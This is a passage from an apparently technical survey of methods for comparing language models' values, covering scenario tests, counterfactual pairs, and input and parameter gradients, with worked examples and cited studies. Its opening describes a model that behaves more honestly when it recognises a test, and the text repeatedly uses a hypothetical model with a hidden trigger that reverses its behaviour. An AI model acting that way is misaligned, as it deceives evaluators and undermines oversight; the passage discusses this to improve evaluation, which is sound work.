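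Models can also recognise tests. An invented dilemma is often tidier and more dramatic than what users write, and a published test may appear in the training data of later models. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test is the reverse of C, because its marker is present in the tests and absent in use. Suppose a new version tells unwelcome truths 30 percentage points less often than the old one in ordinary use, but matches the old one whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises four tests in five, the 30-point gap appears in only a fifth of the tests, so the measured gap is 6 points, which is within a tolerance of 10. More tests of the same kind would reduce the margin of error around 6 points without bringing the estimate closer to 30. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* requires prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest supplier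 cannot spot the audit and route it to a better model. Testers of values have the same reason to base scenarios on real requests, with private details removed.

### Where scenario tests fit

Scenario tests suit a tester who can see only the models' outputs but has a fairly clear idea of which conflicts matter. A company about to switch AI suppliers can collect a few hundred difficult requests from its own customers, run each several times on both models, and have people read the responses where the models differ most. A hospital and a bank would collect different requests and might reach opposite conclusions about the same two models.

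The tests also work well as a routine check on updates, since the developer can keep the scenarios, the judge and the original model's scores fixed, and add new scenarios whenever users report a failure. With 500 scenarios and 20 runs of each model per scenario, the judge scores 20,000 responses. A developer who does this before every release can state, with a margin of error, how far typical behaviour has moved on the conflicts in the set. To rule out a rare trigger such as C's, the developer would have to look inside the model or search for the trigger deliberately.

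## Comparing how responses change when one feature of the situation changes

Models A and B agree whenever the stakes equal the distress, but a tester can tell them apart by raising only the distress in one of these situations and asking both models again. A counterfactual pair is two versions of a situation that differ in only one chosen feature. Such pairs show which features affect a model's responses and how strongly, which a list of single answers does not.

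### A value and a surface feature that always go together

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to test what language models learn from a person's choices. A patient who keeps choosing doctors who explain things carefully may, by coincidence, have chosen only family doctors. From those choices, an assistant could reasonably conclude either that the patient wants explanations or that the patient likes family medicine.

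Each trial of the benchmark deliberately pairs a value with another feature, then swaps the pairing. In one trial, the model reads up to 40 examples in which a user chooses between two AI legal assistants. One assistant always avoids harm and gives frequent feedback, while the other corrects past errors and gives little feedback. The user always picks the assistant that avoids harm. The model then gets a single test question in which the assistant that avoids harm gives little feedback and the one that corrects errors gives frequent feedback. The model has to predict which one this user would choose, and its prediction shows whether it followed the value or the feedback style.

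The values are six moral duties adapted from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping faith and repairing past wrongs, and the five of Schwartz's basic values that concern other people. The surface features are 20 contrasts, such as formal versus informal address, which crowdworkers had rated as shallow preferences. The researchers drew 400 combinations of values, surface features and settings ranging from healthcare to customer service. They asked each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta 12,000 test questions.

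The benchmark's main measure is the deep value generalisation rate, the share of test questions on which a model predicts the choice that fits the value. A model would score 1 if it always followed the value, 0 if it always followed the surface feature, and 0.5 if it guessed. The average was 0.30, and every model scored below 0.5, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. More examples did not help, and the larger model in a family scored lower than the smaller one in three of five comparisons. Telling the models explicitly to follow the user's underlying values raised the average only to 0.33, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25.

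When the researchers stated the user's value instead of leaving the models to infer it, the models picked the matching option 95% of the time, so the difficulty seems to be working out which value explains the choices. People who knew the value did about as well (91%), but none of the study's human checks asked people to infer it from examples, so there is no human score to compare with 0.30. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rates. All nine models are now old, and current ones may score differently.

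### Using the benchmark on two models

A low rate means that the model predicts this user will care more about feedback than about harm, not that the model itself has those priorities. This prediction matters for an assistant that acts on someone's behalf. To compare two models' own priorities, a tester would have to change the final question to ask which assistant each model would recommend, or let each model act.

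Equal rates are also weak evidence that two models respond alike. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B both followed the value on 24% of questions, but if those were different questions for each model, the two would disagree on 48% of the test. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared answers question by question and found that pairs of models agreed on 74% of questions on average. Agreement was 76.8% for models from the same developer and 72.2% for models from different developers. Two models that each followed the value on a random 30% of questions would agree only 58% of the time, so the models' errors overlap. Each model answered each question once, so some of the remaining disagreement may be noise.

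A tester can learn more by splitting the rate by value. Averaged over the models, the rate was 0.51 when the user's preferred value was tradition and 0.42 when it was universalism, compared with 0.30 overall. Two models with the same overall rate may have quite different rates on individual values, and a tester can use those differences to decide what to examine.

The benchmark would become a set of counterfactual pairs if the tester also asked for a prediction before swapping the surface features. Suppose model M picks the option with the user's value 95% of the time before the swap and 30% after it, while model N goes from 60% to 30%. The models have equal rates after the swap, but M's rate falls by 65 percentage points and N's by only 30, because N had learned little from the examples.

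### A distance between changes

The same reasoning gives a distance between any two models. Let M(x) be the probability that model M tells the user the truth in situation x, and let x′ be the same situation with one feature changed. The counterfactual distance takes each model's change in response, subtracts one change from the other, and averages the size of the result over all pairs:

D(M, N) = Σ w(x, x′) · |[M(x′) − M(x)] − [N(x′) − N(x)]|,

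where the weights w add up to 1. It is a pseudometric.

Suppose the tester starts at s = d = 0.5 and uses two pairs, one that lowers the distress to 0 and one that raises it to 1.

| Model | Probability at d = 0.5 | Change when d falls to 0 | Change when d rises to 1 | Same changes in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | +0.15 | −0.23 | +1 and −1 |
| B | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| D | 0.88 | +0.10 | −0.38 | +2 and −2 |

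With equal weights, the distance between A and B is the average of 0.15 and 0.23, or 0.19. The distance between A and D is the average of 0.05 and 0.15, or 0.10.

A distance of 0 means that every tested change moves both models equally. The models can still respond differently, because any constant gap between them drops out of the formula. For example, a model whose log-odds were always 3 lower than A's would have a distance of 0 from A when the tester measures changes in log-odds. At s = d = 0.5, it would tell the truth with a probability of 0.12, against A's 0.73. The tester therefore also needs to report the ordinary distance between responses. Models with similar responses can also differ in how they change, but this problem is milder, because two models whose probabilities never differ by more than 0.05 cannot differ by more than 0.10 in any change in probability.

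Each term in the sum uses four estimated probabilities, so sampling noise is a bigger problem than when comparing single responses. If the tester estimates every probability from 100 runs, comparing A with itself would give an average distance of about 0.07, which is close to the true distance of 0.10 between A and D. The tester therefore needs a baseline from repeated runs, unless the supplier provides output probabilities.

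Smaller changes in distress have smaller effects, which take even more runs to measure. As the change approaches zero, this becomes a comparison of gradients, which requires a different kind of access to the models.

### Probabilities, log-odds and ratios

D weighs stakes against distress in the same ratio as A, but its probability of telling the truth changes by different amounts. When distress falls, D's probability rises less than A's because it is already 0.88 and can't rise much further. When distress increases to 1, both probabilities fall to 0.5, and D's falls more because it starts higher.

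Using log-odds removes this ceiling effect and makes D's changes exactly twice A's in both directions. But the distance between A and D is then 1, the same as between A and B. On this scale, a model that reacts twice as strongly to distress as A is as different from A as a model that ignores distress.

To see what A and D have in common, the tester also has to vary the stakes and compare the ratio of the distress effect to the stakes effect. Raising the stakes by 0.5 adds 2 to A's log-odds, and raising the distress by 0.5 subtracts 1, so A's ratio is −0.5. D's changes are +4 and −2, which give the same ratio. B's ratio is 0. If the tester uses probabilities instead of log-odds, the ratios are about −1 for A and −3 for D, so they no longer match.

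Ratios of log-odds therefore suit a tester who wants to know whether two models trade one consideration for another at the same rate. But log-odds are harder to estimate when the probability is close to 0 or 1. With no distress, D tells the truth 98% of the time, so there is about a one-in-six chance that it will do so in all of a hundred runs, which would make the estimated log-odds infinite.

### Feature effects in self-driving car dilemmas

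Researchers already use a similar distance with the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which 2.3 million people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) put the experiment's dilemmas to four language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the comparison to 75 model configurations, with up to 10,000 scenarios each. The scenarios varied nine features, including the age, number and species of those at risk.

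For each feature, Takemoto computed the average marginal component effect, which is the change in the probability of sparing someone when that feature changes, averaged over the other features. The distance between a model and people is the Euclidean distance between the model's nine effects and the nine human averages. Larger models tended to be closer to people, and a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%.

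Two models that are equally far from human choices can be up to twice that far from each other, because they may differ from people in opposite directions. A tester comparing two models therefore has to compute the distance between the models' lists of effects. The 2023 study and its follow-up, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), used such lists to group models with similar preferences.

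### Changing the facts in cancer cases

*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) shows how much a comparison of ordinary answers can miss. Six models recommended treatment for 224 cancer cases, and a standard rubric scored how closely their recommendations matched those of a panel of oncologists. Turk then edited the patient records and asked the models again. One edit changed a tumour from positive to negative for HER2, a protein that some drugs target, so a model should stop recommending those drugs.

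Before running any model, Turk wrote down how the recommendations should change after each type of edit. A judge model gave 1 for the correct change, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none, and the average is the causal sensitivity score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored 0.575 on the rubric, but their sensitivity scores were 0.394 and 0.309. When the edits added a failed earlier treatment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.766 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.582. When the edits deleted mentions of biomarkers, GPT-5.4 scored higher, at 0.394 against 0.269, a reversal that the average over all edits partly hides.

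Across the six models, the rubric and the sensitivity score gave nearly opposite rankings. With so few models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.36), so the study does not establish that the two measures generally conflict. *MedEinst*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, found a related problem using 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair had an ordinary case and a version with evidence altered to point to a different diagnosis. Leading models were highly accurate on the ordinary cases but often got the altered version wrong even when they had solved the original.

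Both studies measure clinical competence more than values, and both score responses against a correct answer. Measuring the distance between two models doesn't require one. If two assistants react differently when a patient says that the news would be devastating, the tester can record the difference without first deciding how an assistant should react.

The result can also depend on how the models receive the facts. Turk also let the models look up sections of the patient's chart instead of giving them the whole record. On edits to surgical history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.070 to 0.273, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.050, although both models looked up the same sections. The gap between them grew from 0.02 to 0.22 without any change to either model. A tester should therefore present the pairs in the form the models will receive in use.

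### Whether one model ignores what another ignores

Some comparisons focus on which changes to an input leave a model's output the same. Rawal and Toneva (2023) developed a test for this in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*. They searched for small edits, such as swapping a word for a synonym, that changed a reference model's output as little as possible. They then made the same edits to a target model's inputs and counted how often its answer also stayed the same. Two models can pass this test while disagreeing on every answer. For example, swapping synonyms might not change the decisions of either a strict content filter or a lenient one.

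The test is not symmetric because the reference model determines the edits. When B is the reference, the search can produce a pair with s = 0.25 in which distress rises from 0 to 1, because B ignores distress. A's log-odds go from 1 to −1, and its favoured response switches from telling to withholding, so A does not share B's invariance and fails the test. When A is the reference, the search might raise the stakes by 0.25 and the distress by 0.5, which leaves A's log-odds unchanged. B becomes slightly more likely to tell but still favours telling, as it does whenever the stakes are above zero. B therefore passes every test that uses A as the reference.

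Rawal and Toneva found that larger BERT language models shared most of the invariances of smaller ones, but smaller models often did not share those of larger ones. They also found a weakness in counting only whether the favoured answer changes. A network with no pretraining, which labelled every text as positive, got a perfect score because its answer never changed. The same weakness favours B in the example above.

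Their second measure reduces the problem by giving less credit when the two models' output probabilities change by different amounts. Like the counterfactual distance, it uses the difference between the two changes, but it still covers only edits that the reference model ignores. A tester who wants a single symmetric number can run the test in both directions and average the results.

The asymmetry is useful to a developer updating a model. If the old version gives the same advice whatever the user's gender, the developer can use it as the reference and check whether the new version does too. Rawal and Toneva also tested gender swaps, such as replacing "men" with "women" in a sentence. Among edits that did not affect BERT's output, gender swaps and synonym swaps left the output of DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, unchanged about equally often. Typing errors left it unchanged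 less often.

### Changing only one feature

All these measures assume that the tester can change one feature and nothing else. In the invented example, the tester only has to change a number. In a real message, a writer who makes the user sound more distressed may also make the news sound more important. Suppose an edit meant to raise d from 0.5 to 1 also raises s from 0.5 to 0.75. A's log-odds stay at 1 because the two changes cancel, while B's probability of telling rises by 0.09. The tester would conclude that A ignores distress and B responds to it, when the reverse is true.

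Very short edits reduce this risk. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) wrote pairs of phrases that differ in one to three tokens, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Five annotators who did not know the purpose of each pair judged which version was better and by what kind of standard. The researchers kept the 227 of 242 pairs for which at least four annotators gave the intended answers. They also presented every pair with and without the word "morally", because a model might react to that word instead of the conduct described.

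Short edits do not work for features that run through a whole text, such as tone, so researchers often ask a language model to rewrite the text. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that these rewrites change other things too. When GPT-4o turned a negative text into a positive one, it nearly always corrected the typing errors. The researchers were studying reward models, which score language models' answers, and could not tell how much of a higher score came from the correct spelling.

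To correct for this, the researchers use two rewrites. The rewriter makes the negative text positive, then turns that version back into a negative one, and the researchers compare the two rewritten texts, which both have correct spelling. The method gives an unbiased estimate if the rewriter makes the same kinds of incidental change in both directions and if those changes add to the score independently of the feature under study. It would not separate distress from stakes if making a message more distressing raises the stakes and making it calmer lowers them.

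Comparing two models removes some of these errors, since any incidental effect that is equal in both cancels when one model's change is subtracted from the other's. But the effect may not be equal, because the two models may react differently to good spelling.

### Keeping the edited text believable

Changing one fact can leave a situation that makes no sense. Turk used automatic search and replace, which sometimes changed one part of a long record and left other parts implying the original fact. Medical annotators checked 49 cases with edited surgical histories, and at least one annotator found 29 of them medically incoherent. Some edited records described surgery meant to cure a patient whose cancer had already spread. A model that sensibly refused to act on such a record scored 0, the same as a model that had missed the change.

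All six models scored at most 0.172 on these surgical edits. Scores were also low in the cases that no annotator had flagged, but there were only 20 of these, between one and five for each model. Turk also wrote the scoring rules alone, without an independent clinical review. The surgical results are therefore a poor basis for deciding which model is more sensitive to a patient's history.

In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues changed single details, such as a patient's age or a vital sign, in both real intensive-care notes and notes written from a template. Templates make it easier to change one detail without altering others, while real notes are closer to what a model will process in use. If two models differ in the same way on both kinds of note, the artificial text is probably not the cause.

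### Features that nobody varies, and features that interact

The tester also has to choose the right features. Adding C's rare marker to the situation at s = d = 0.5 lowers C's probability of telling by 0.46 and leaves A's unchanged, so a single counterfactual pair that varies the marker would reveal the difference between them. If the marker is absent, pairs that vary only stakes and distress will not reveal it, however many the tester uses.

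Even with the right features, averages can hide differences. Suppose rising distress increases a new model's probability of telling by 0.2 when the stakes are high and decreases it by 0.2 when they are low. If both levels of stakes are equally common, the average effect of distress is 0. B never reacts to distress, so its average effect is also 0. The Moral Machine distance averages each feature's effect before comparing the models, so it would miss this difference. The counterfactual distance compares the models pair by pair before averaging and gives 0.2, provided the pairs include both high and low stakes.

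The average effect also depends on which situations the tester includes. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) cites the original definition, which takes the average over the joint distribution of all the other attributes. Raising the distress from 0 to 1 lowers A's probability of telling by 0.38 when the stakes are 0 or 0.5, but only by 0.10 when they are 1. Two testers with different mixtures of stakes would therefore report different effects for the same model, so they need to use the same mixture to compare models.

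Testing every combination quickly becomes a lot of work. Nine features with two levels each have 512 combinations, and ten features with three levels each have 59,049. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compared people's ratings of short descriptions with those of language models. The models rated every combination, while people may have rated only a sample. Models don't get tired, so a tester can cover all 512 combinations of a small set of features. With a larger set, the tester has to decide in advance which interactions are plausible enough to test.

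### Where counterfactual pairs work best

The method suits decisions that depend on a few identifiable facts. A bank comparing two models that advise on loans can change an applicant's nationality in one field of a form, keep the income and debts the same, and see which model's advice changes. The bank needs no access to the models' internals. With 200 pairs of forms and 20 runs of each form, the two models produce 16,000 responses in total, about as many as in an ordinary scenario test.

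Counterfactual pairs also help a customer tell whether two models respond to the same reasons when one is generally more cautious than the other. One model may refuse more often in every situation, yet both may become more willing to help by the same amount when a user explains a legitimate purpose. The customer might correct this constant difference with an instruction, but would find it harder to correct a model that ignores the explanation.

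Comparisons that change one feature work less well for long personal conversations, where distress shows in many small details and a writer can't change it without changing much else. A tester can instead pair real conversations that differ in distress but are otherwise as similar as possible, though other differences between them may explain part of the result.

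## Comparing gradients

The two situations in a counterfactual pair can differ in the user's distress by half the scale or by a hundredth of it. As the difference shrinks towards zero, its effect per unit approaches the slope of the model's response at that point. A model's input gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each feature of the situation. Researchers who compare gradients may mean this list or the parameter gradient, which is the rate at which a response changes with each of the model's trained weights. Two models can match on either gradient and differ on the other. The input gradient describes how small changes to the situation would affect the model's current response, while the parameter gradient describes how further training would affect it.

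### Slopes and angles

Model A's log-odds of telling the user an unwelcome truth are 4s − 2d, where s is the stakes and d is the distress, so its input gradient is (4, −2). Model B's gradient is (2, 0) and Model D's is (8, −4). Each gradient is the same in every situation because the log-odds are linear in s and d.

The usual way to compare two gradients g and h is their cosine similarity,

cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (|g| |h|),

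where g · h multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and |g| is the length of g. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

| Compared with A | Gradient of the log-odds | Cosine | Angle | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (2, 0) | 0.89 | 27° | 2.8 |
| C, no marker | (4, −2) | 1 | 0° | 0 |
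| C, marker present | (−4, 2) | −1 | 180° | 8.9 |
| D | (8, −4) | 1 | 0° | 4.5 |

The cosine, like the ratio of the distress effect to the stakes effect, doesn't distinguish A from D. D is further from A than B is in straight-line distance, which also depends on how strongly each model reacts.

The cosine is high, at 0.89, even though B ignores distress entirely, because stakes account for most of the length of A's gradient. With more features, ignoring one can lower the cosine even less. If one model weighs 100 features equally and another weighs 99 of them the same way but ignores the last, which could be whether the user is a child, their cosine is 0.995.

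The cosine also depends on units. If the tester recorded distress on a scale from 0 to 10, A's slope would be −0.2 per unit and the cosine between A's gradient and B's would rise to 0.999. The tester therefore has to fix the scales in advance and report the slope for each feature. If a single number is needed, the angle is better than 1 minus the cosine, which can violate the triangle inequality. A model that always refuses has a gradient of zero, so its angle to any other model is undefined.

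Klabunde and colleagues describe a version of this measure that Jones and colleagues used on image classifiers. It takes the absolute value of each slope before computing the cosine. Using absolute values makes sense for finding which pixels matter, but it discards the signs. A and C favour opposite responses when the marker is present, yet this version would give them a perfect score of 1.

The same survey covers measures that use one model's gradient to look for an input change that alters its output, then try that change on the other model. Starting from s = d = 0.5, A moves toward withholding fastest when the stakes fall by twice as much as the distress rises. At s = 0.1 and d = 0.7, A's probability of telling has fallen from 0.73 to 0.27 and D's from 0.88 to 0.12, but B still tells with probability 0.55. This test separates B from A more clearly than the cosine does. It also needs the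 weights of only one model, so a tester could use an open model to find changes to try on a closed one.

### Near-certain answers

Gradients of probabilities can differ greatly from gradients of log-odds. When there are two possible responses, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds. At s = d = 0.5, A's probability gradient is (0.79, −0.39). At s = 1 and d = 0, where A's probability of telling is 0.98, it shrinks to about (0.07, −0.04). This flattening of the probability near 0 and 1 is called saturation.

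A tester who looked only at the second situation might conclude that neither feature matters much to A. B's probability gradient there is (0.21, 0), so B appears three times as sensitive to stakes as A, although B's log-odds respond only half as strongly as A's. The slope is also inaccurate for larger changes. It implies that going from no distress to the maximum would lower A's probability of telling by about 0.04, but the actual fall is 0.10.

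Saturation is a particular problem for comparisons of values, because developers try to make models almost certain on the most serious questions. If a model refuses 99.9% of requests for help with a weapon, the gradient of its refusal probability is close to zero. The tester can't tell from this gradient whether the model would still refuse someone who claimed to be a police officer.

Using log-odds largely solves the problem for a tester who can read the output probabilities. The cosine also helps, because p(1 − p) shrinks every slope in the list by the same factor. Neither helps much if the tester has only sampled answers. Raising the distress by 0.1 from s = d = 0.5 lowers A's probability of telling by 0.04, and measuring that change with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 4,100 runs of each version.

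### From numbers to text

Stakes and distress are numbers in the example, but a real message consists of words. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A tester with the weights can compute the slope of a response with respect to each of these numbers in a single backward pass through the network. But a slightly altered embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word, so the slopes describe how the response changes for inputs that nobody can type. Models from different developers also split the same sentence into different tokens and often use embeddings of different lengths, so their slopes can't be compared entry by entry.

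The tester can avoid this problem by measuring the slope in a chosen direction. This requires a calm and a distressed version of the same message with equal numbers of tokens. The tester then computes how fast the log-odds change as the embeddings of the calm version start to move towards those of the distressed version. The result is one number for each model and pair, whichever tokeniser the model uses. Equal token counts are hard to arrange, but Liga and colleagues achieved them for their pairs of short phrases in all 14 models they studied. The slope at the starting point may still be a poor estimate of the effect of the full edit, so the tester should also run the models on both versions of some messages.

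Slopes also vary from point to point. Suppose a model has A's log-odds plus a small ripple, 0.05 × sin(100d). Its probability of telling never differs from A's by more than 0.013, but its slope for distress swings between −7 and 3. The tester would find that more distress makes the model less likely to tell at one point and more likely to tell a tiny step away. Gradient measures are based on the assumption, described by Klabunde and colleagues, that similar models have similar gradients, and it fails here. Averaging slopes over many nearby points smooths out the ripple. Averaging does not help with C if the marker works only when the whole string is present, because the slope is then zero everywhere short of the full string.

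*Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates input gradients without the weights, to detect unlicensed copies of language models. Its method, ZeroPrint, starts with a request to complete some computer code and makes variants by replacing words with close synonyms. A separate program converts every input and output into a list of 768 numbers, so that models with different tokenisers can be compared. ZeroPrint then fits the table of slopes that best predicts the change in output from the change in input, and correlates one model's table with another's.

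The researchers tested this on 149 models derived from seven base models, with 200 queries to each. A model and its derivative scored higher than an unrelated pair 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best rival method that needs no weights reached 66%. One that needs the original model's weights but not the suspected copy's reached 71%, and one with access to the models' internals reached 90%. The task is difficult partly because the method estimates each table's roughly 590,000 entries from only four variants of a request, then averages over two requests. Using 14 variants raised the result to 78%. When the researchers replaced the code with questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, the result fell to 62%.

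ZeroPrint identifies where a model came from, so it measures behavior that survives further training. A test of values would need edits that might make a moral difference, such as replacing "annoyed" with "devastated", rather than synonym swaps, which should make none. Measuring a handful of morally relevant features instead of 768 numbers would take far fewer queries and be almost the same as using ordinary counterfactual pairs.

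### Comparing how models would learn

Parameter gradients present a more basic problem, because the weights of two models do not correspond. Wu, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification*, point out that a matrix with the same name measures 1,024 by 4,096 in a Llama model and 1,024 by 2,304 in a Gemma model. They avoid matching entries by feeding noise into each layer, computing the gradients of the layer's weights, and keeping only summary statistics such as the mean and the standard deviation. In a test with 58 models, they used these summaries to assign 94% to the correct family out of five. However, these are gradients of the size of a layer's output, not of anything the model says. A measure that recognises families can therefore miss differences in values within a family, such as those between a Llama model and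 a version trained to flatter its users.

A better solution is to compare relations between situations. For each pair of situations x and x′, the tester computes the inner product of the two parameter gradients within one model:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where f is the response, here the log-odds of telling, and ∇ collects its slopes with respect to all the weights. The values of K for every pair of situations form a table. Both models' tables have one row and one column per situation, so the tester can compare them entry by entry even if one model has a hundred times as many weights.

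Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, derive what each entry means. Suppose a trainer wants to raise f(x) by a small amount ε while changing the weights as little as possible. The trainer moves the weights along ∇f(x), by ε∇f(x) / |∇f(x)|². To first order, the response in the other situation then changes by

ε · K(x, x′) / K(x, x).

If this ratio is 1, training the model to be more honest in the first situation makes it more honest in the second by the same amount. If it is 0, the second response does not change, and if it is negative, the model becomes less honest in the second situation. The table therefore shows how further training in one situation would change the values a model expresses in another.

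Charpiat and colleagues wanted to explain why a network trained on maps with misplaced building outlines placed buildings more accurately than the maps did. The median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5. They attribute this to the network averaging the errors in examples it treats as similar, and K measures that similarity.

### Equal tables, different values

Suppose A, B and D are linear models whose trainable weights are the numbers in front of s and d. The slope of the log-odds with respect to the first weight is s, and with respect to the second it is d, whatever the weights happen to be. Every entry is therefore ss′ + dd′, and the three models have identical tables:

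| | Important, painless | Trivial, painful | Middling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important, painless (s = 1, d = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Trivial, painful (s = 0, d = 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Middling (s = d = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a trainer raises the log-odds by 1 in the middling situation, they also rise by 1 in each of the others, in all three models. A becomes 5s − d, B becomes 3s + d and D becomes 9s − 3d. The models still differ because they started from different points. When the news is trivial and painful, A and D are still more likely to withhold it than to tell it. B used to be equally likely to do either and is now more likely to tell it, and this likelihood increases with how much the news hurts.

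Models that behave identically can also have different tables. For example, a version of A with an extra layer could compute 2 × (2s − d), with the 2 in front adjustable as well as the two weights inside the brackets. This version gives exactly the same responses as A, but raising its log-odds by 1 for important, painless news lowers them by 0.25 for trivial, painful news. Making the same change to A would not affect its log-odds for trivial, painful news.

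*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) defines the kernel distance between two tables as 1 minus the cosine between them, treating each table as one long list of numbers. This distance is 0 between A and B, and about 0.07 between A and its behavioural copy. A tester who took it for a distance between current values would wrongly conclude that A's values are closer to B's than to its copy's.

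The table is incomplete even as a forecast. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a 2026 paper about models that refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, splits the effect of a training step into three factors. These are the table, the model's current probabilities for the prompt being tested, and the size of the error on the training example. The paper does this for the first token of a response, since later tokens complicate the analysis. For instance, an ordinary training step towards telling raises the log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, the probability that the model would have withheld. In the middling situation, that probability is 0.27 for A and 0.12 for D, so the same step moves D less than half as far, although their tables are equal.

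### Image classifiers in 2020

The best-known attempt to compare networks through gradients is *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients* (Tang, Maddox and colleagues, 2020). It avoids parameter gradients because they take a lot of computation, possibly a separate backward pass for each input. Instead, it takes two lists of numbers from a chosen layer for each input: the layer's output, or features, and the gradient of the training loss with respect to those features. The features show how the network encodes the input, and the gradient shows which way that encoding would have to move to reduce the loss.

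The researchers compute the loss against a target taken from the network's own predictions. If they used the predictions unchanged, the slopes would average out to zero, so they first soften the predictions by taking the square root of each probability and rescaling. A prediction of 0.73 against 0.27 becomes 0.62 against 0.38. They then build one table of inner products from the features and another from the slopes, and multiply the two tables entry by entry.

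The product resembles one layer's contribution to K. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) shows that, in a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the inner product of two parameter gradients splits into a part from the layer's inputs and a part from the slopes at its output. Tang and colleagues take both parts from the layer's output and use the loss instead of the response, so their table does not show how training on one input affects the response to another.

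They compare tables mainly with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which has the same form as the cosine in the kernel distance. A table for N inputs has N² entries, and the number of steps in the comparison is proportional to N³, so they first compress the data by sketching. They assign each input to one of M buckets at random, randomly flip or keep the sign of all its numbers, and add the numbers to the bucket. The inner products between buckets approximately preserve the main structure of the full table. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 buckets, the table shrinks from 100 million entries to one million.

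Sketching also lets researchers compare networks on datasets of different sizes, because both tables end up M by M. But Tang and colleagues prove an error bound only for the case where both networks receive the same inputs and the same random buckets, and they acknowledge that guarantees are difficult to give otherwise. This is another reason to put both models in the same situations when comparing their values.

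The researchers trained 33 image classifiers, with ten 18-layer networks and one 50-layer network for each of three datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain natural images in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers in 10 classes. They decided that a sensible measure should rate networks trained on the same dataset as the most similar. It should also rate the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks as more similar to each other than to the SVHN networks, and the CIFAR-10 networks as closer than the CIFAR-100 networks to the SVHN networks, because CIFAR-10 and SVHN both have ten classes. A measure combining features with gradients met all three expectations. A measure using features alone identified networks trained on the same dataset but gave uninterpretable scores across datasets.

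This is reasonable evidence that gradients carry information about the task a network has learned. It is weak support for using gradients to compare values, because success meant matching the researchers' intuitions about datasets, not predicting how two networks would respond to new inputs. The networks were also small classifiers with a fixed list of possible answers.

### How far ahead the table can predict

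Later research has mostly used the full table K, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, to study how networks learn. The main difficulty is that K depends on the current weights, so it changes during the training whose effects it is meant to predict. In small image networks, Fort and colleagues found that the table changed rapidly in the first few passes through the training data and then more steadily. A table from the start of training would therefore provide little information about the finished network.

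Fine-tuning a finished language model seems to change the table less. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the table's overall size changes during fine-tuning but its directional structure stays very stable. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland also found that the relative influence of one input on others remains roughly constant. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) cites work by Malladi and colleagues in which predictions from the table at the pretrained weights resembled the results of fine-tuning with prompts. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to align models with human preferences.

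Predictions about longer training are much weaker. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) used a gradient-based method to predict how image classifiers would perform after training on different subsets of their data. On the ImageNet dataset, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was only about 0.21, where 1 would be perfect. Part of the shortfall comes from randomness in training, which no method could predict.

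The same study shows that models can react similarly to training data even when they perform differently. As with A and B, a similar reaction is therefore no evidence that two models give similar answers today. The researchers trained language models of several sizes on ten different selections of text. The selections that raised or lowered the losses of a model with 760 million weights generally did the same to a model with 57 million, although the small model had used 175 times less computing power. On some tests, small models did no better than guessing, yet their results still correlated closely with the large model's. The correlation was weaker for the smallest models on two of the six test sets.

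A tester can also measure the effect of training directly, without computing gradients. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) proposes training a model on a single example and recording how its outputs change on other inputs. To compare two assistants, a tester could train a copy of each to tell the truth in one scenario and then test both copies on the others. This takes more computation per scenario, but it captures effects that a first-order estimate misses. A customer could do this through a supplier's fine-tuning service, without access to the weights.

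### Gradients of moral judgements

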